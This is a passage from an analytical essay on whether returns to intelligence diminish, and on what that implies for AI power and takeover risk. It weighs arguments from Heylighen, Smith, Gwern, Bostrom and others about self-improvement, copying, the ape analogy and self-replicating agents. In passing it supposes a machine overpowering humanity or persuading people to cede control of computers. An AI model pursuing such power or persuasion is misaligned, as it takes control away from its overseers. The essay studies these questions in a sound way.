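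But by that rule the team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built a machine with an intelligence of 1. If the team managed to build one with an intelligence of 2, then the team could overcome a difficulty of 4. That machine, being twice as able as the team, could overcome a difficulty of 8 and so build a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8. The intelligence of later machines would approach 4. Self-improvement would level off, as Naam expected, but at four times the intelligence of the team that started it.

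A sceptic could defend the argument for one task at a time. For example, the computation needed to simulate molecules exactly becomes enormous as the molecules get larger. If good approximations needed nearly as much computation, and slightly larger simulations weren't much more useful, then even a far more intelligent machine would gain little from running them. To reach a conclusion about AI in general, the sceptic would have to show that most of the important tasks are like this.

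### Falling short of omniscience

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated. More computing greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess and coding. But most real decisions concern complex systems such as people, markets and ecosystems. Reliable information about these is limited, so additional reasoning has diminishing returns. He concludes that computation alone is unlikely to give a machine the "near-omniscient power" that he thinks existential-risk scenarios assume.

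Heylighen's conclusion is almost certainly true, but it leaves open whether a machine could be much more powerful than people. Humans are nowhere near omniscient and can't predict next month's weather in detail, yet they have driven many species to extinction. The conclusion is reassuring only if a machine would have to be nearly omniscient to overpower humanity, or if its returns to intelligence would run out before it had enough power to do so.

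His example of crime shows the gap between exact prediction and useful prediction. He writes that no system could predict exactly which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has the data. But he accepts that crime statistics can reveal rough patterns of where and when crimes happen. A police force could use those patterns alone to send officers to the right streets.

Heylighen also discusses a machine that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. The obstacles would include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and the remedies would interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites, but metal can rust. He is right that no machine could remove every obstacle. Human builders can't either, yet most of their buildings stay standing because they deal with the most likely problems in advance and repair the rest.

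Another argument is that reflection can't supply new facts, so a machine has to interact with the world to learn about it. Heylighen thinks people are best placed to do this, with the help of AI, sensors and robots. Data would then be a complementary input that limits what reasoning alone can achieve. How much it limits a machine depends on whether the machine can operate instruments itself or get people to do so.

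He cites early evidence that AI agents do much worse than people on open-ended research. This evidence helps show how capable current systems are, but it can't show how much power a far more capable system would gain.

Heylighen warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because natural selection might then turn them into parasites like computer viruses, but far more dangerous because of their intelligence. Such agents would be dangerous even if they were far from omniscient. He dismisses a takeover by present language models mainly on the grounds that they have no drive to survive or dominate and have absorbed human values from text. That argument doesn't need any premise about returns to intelligence.

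What the premise about returns does count against is any story in which a superintelligence foresees every countermove years in advance.

### An unchanged world

In a 2026 Noahpinion essay, Noah Smith writes that machines smarter than people have arrived, "and yet…the world remains much the same". People still have their jobs, and productivity is growing fairly well but not amazingly. He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to a leading AI model for an hour and then to your ten smartest friends. Sosin expects the model to seem smarter, but he thinks superintelligence has turned out to be "kind of incremental". Smith also quotes the science writer Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged".

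Someone might conclude that intelligence adds little power. Smith reports that some people use diminishing returns to intelligence itself to explain why the world hasn't changed, though he, Teslo and Sosin all have more complicated views. Teslo blames governance and other "frictions", and Sosin expects AI to reshape the economy.

The inference holds only if AI has had enough time to show most of its effects. Suppose one technology will eventually raise output by 5% and takes firms five years to adopt, while another will raise it by 40% and takes 40 years. If adoption is steady, each adds one percentage point a year. After three years, each has raised output by 3%, so nobody could tell from output alone which technology was which.

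There are good reasons to think that some of AI's effects are slow. The Milken Institute's *The Architecture Problem* argues that the gains from a new productive force stay marginal, sometimes for decades, until institutions rebuild themselves around it. Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* reports that the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, sees "a large gap between exposure and actual use", with businesses making little use of AI in their core work. It also reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that effective adoption could add up to half a percentage point to annual world growth over the medium term. An extra half point of growth every year would make world output about 5% higher after ten years and about 28% higher after fifty.

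Rapid growth can also be easy to miss at first in a single look at the whole economy. According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists, some of whom work at Anthropic, finds that the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year but is hard to detect in national statistics. At that rate, something that began at 0.01% of the economy would make up only about 0.2% a year later, then more than 4% the year after. Such growth couldn't last long, and the size of an industry is a poor measure of what its products achieve.

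Other arguments are about small effects. In the Korea Times opinion piece *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), Ian Goldin of Oxford points out that manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies. If AI doubled productivity in those sectors and did nothing elsewhere, total output would rise by only 20%. Goldin expects AI to have little effect on productivity in care, construction and hospitality.

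This argument avoids the confusion because it is about a total, but its result depends on the two numbers he uses. If productivity in those sectors rose tenfold, the same arithmetic would give a gain of 180%, although people might not value ten times as much legal work at anywhere near ten times as much. A gain of 20% isn't obviously small either. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the current American rate of 2%, which Goldin calls "paltry".

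In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo treats slow and small effects together. Responding to Dario Amodei's suggestion that better-designed drugs could shorten trials to about a year, she writes that the most significant barriers to progress "are rarely a lack of intelligence". If she is right, the marginal return to intelligence in medicine is currently low. The total that intelligence could eventually add would depend on how long the other barriers last and whether it can help remove them.

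Sosin gives a reason to expect some effects to stay small. In his view, we know only scattered facts, and reasoning fills the space between them. This works extremely well in mathematics and coding, where the space is smooth and people can check the answers. It works badly in complex systems, where better reasoning can't supply the missing facts. But reasoning can achieve more whenever someone collects more facts, and deciding which ones to collect also takes intelligence.

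A modest effect from present AI, which is superhuman in some ways, is also weak evidence about machines that exceed people at nearly everything. An hour's conversation mostly tests knowledge and quick reasoning, not whether a machine could run a laboratory for five years.

Recent AI models haven't transformed the economy in the short time that firms have had them, with existing institutions and equipment. That is evidence against forecasts that superhuman machines will transform everything within months of arriving.

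### Copies, speed and data

Smith describes François Chollet's view as a conjecture that intelligence has diminishing returns. But Chollet uses the comparison with a nearly perfect sphere to make the stronger claim that smart people are already fairly close to an optimum. If that were true of every ability that matters, little gain would remain.

Smith himself had suggested something similar about certain abilities. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better at choosing lunch, but choosing lunch brings very little power, so a limit on that ability hardly matters.

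Smith nevertheless expects large gains from AI, even if no machine ever becomes far better than people at the kinds of thinking people do best. One reason is that companies can run more copies of an AI agent by building more data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Robots could extend this advantage to physical work.

Another is the ability to handle large amounts of data. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody fully knows how, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. AI that monitored a factory through sensors and smart glasses might learn such tricks and suggest improvements much faster than people could. Smith also suspects that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people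 to grasp but not for machines to use. Language may be one example, since AI learned to produce it without anyone finding simple rules.

Smith's factory example is plausible, but his essay doesn't test it at any scale, and he offers the cloud laws as speculation. Copying is much more certain, because anyone with a model's files and enough computers can run it many times. The value of copying depends on how well the copies can divide up the work.

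Suppose that returns to thinking diminish steeply, so that every tenfold increase in thinking only doubles what gets done. A million copies of an AI that each think ten times as fast as a person do ten million times as much thinking as one person. That is seven tenfold increases, so they achieve $2^7=128$ times as much. But they do only ten times as much thinking as an organisation of a million equally able people, so they achieve twice as much as that organisation.

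Both comparisons use the same machines and the same curve. The first shows how a machine no cleverer than a person could still greatly outdo any individual, and the second shows why that might not be enough to overpower a large government. In both cases, the copies would also need electricity, equipment and other inputs to turn their thinking into results.

Advantages such as copying can count as part of an AI's intelligence or as something else that comes with it. If a million cooperating copies count as one very intelligent system, copying extends the range of intelligence. If each copy counts separately, copying increases the power an AI has at the same level of intelligence. Either way, an estimate of what AI could do has to include the copies, and evidence that the best single mind can't improve much doesn't account for them.

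### Apes, humans and machines

People who expect AI to be very powerful often compare humans with other apes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate would likewise depend on what a superintelligent machine did. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

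Bostrom claimed only that such a machine *could* become very powerful. A bolder version of the analogy holds that machines will dominate humans as much as humans dominate other animals. Sosin says people were told to expect this kind of machine, with thoughts as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's.

The bolder version applies the average return between apes and humans to the range above humans. In the invented example where the ape has power 10 and the human 100, one extra unit of intelligence adds 90 units of power. At that rate, the modest machine would have a power of 280 and the extreme one 1,720, but their actual powers are 130 and 370. The prediction also requires an estimate of how far above humans the machine will be, which can't be derived from the comparison with apes.

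Gwern argues from animals more carefully. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. He doubts that intelligence rises anywhere near as fast as neuron count, so each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before. Yet humans came to control the Earth. This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns to brain size must have kept the largest gains small, but it is still about the past.

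He also tells a parable about two worms with 302 neurons each. One worm wonders whether some creature could exceed worms by as much as worms exceed bacteria. The other replies that mazes get exponentially harder as they get larger, so extra neurons would hardly help. Within about a week, a steamroller flattens their compost heap to make way for houses.

The sceptical worm's argument was bad, and a person who argues the same way could be just as wrong. But the parable works because we already know that humans exist. A child who has gone from random moves to perfect play at noughts and crosses has also improved enormously, and would be wrong to expect to improve that much again.

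Defenders of the analogy can drop the claim about equal degrees and argue instead that nobody knows of a reason for the curve to bend just above the human level. The birth canal and the food supply may have limited human brains, but they don't limit data centres. Bostrom suggested that humans are probably close to the *least* intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they started one soon after becoming able to. It would then be a strange coincidence if they were also close to the maximum.

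This is a good reason to expect that minds could become much more intelligent than ours, but a weaker reason to expect power to keep rising steeply. A long range of possible intelligence doesn't determine how much power each increase in intelligence adds.

Critics can also suggest possible reasons for a bend. Humans may have gained most of their advantage by crossing a threshold that lets culture accumulate, which could happen only once. Other inputs may limit what additional intelligence can achieve. People also build AI systems and own the computers they run on, whereas chimpanzees never designed humans, read their plans or controlled their food supply. People could use some AI systems to defend themselves against others. A machine would therefore start from a very different position from the first humans, even if it were as far ahead of people in intelligence as those humans were of chimpanzees.

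None of these reasons shows that the curve bends near the human level. Control over computers is also useful only while people keep it, and an intelligent machine might persuade them to give it up. Defenders can reasonably claim that an earlier gain in intelligence came with an enormous gain in power, and that nobody has shown the next one would be small. That justifies taking seriously the possibility of another large gain in power, which is close to Bostrom's original point, but we can't infer from it how powerful a particular machine would be.

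### Five questions to ask

An argument about AI power is much easier to check once its author has answered these questions:

- Which range of intelligence is it about? A study of lawyers, a comparison with chimpanzees and a forecast about superhuman machines all cover different ones.
- Which stage is it about? An argument may concern the cost of making a machine more intelligent, or what the machine could do afterwards.
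- Which ceiling does it assume, if any? There could be a limit on accuracy at one task, on output from existing equipment, or on power itself.
- How far above present human performance is that ceiling? If it is a long way up, we also need to know how much power a machine would have before reaching it.
- Over what time? A limit that holds for three years may be gone in thirty, but three years can be long enough to decide who wins a contest.
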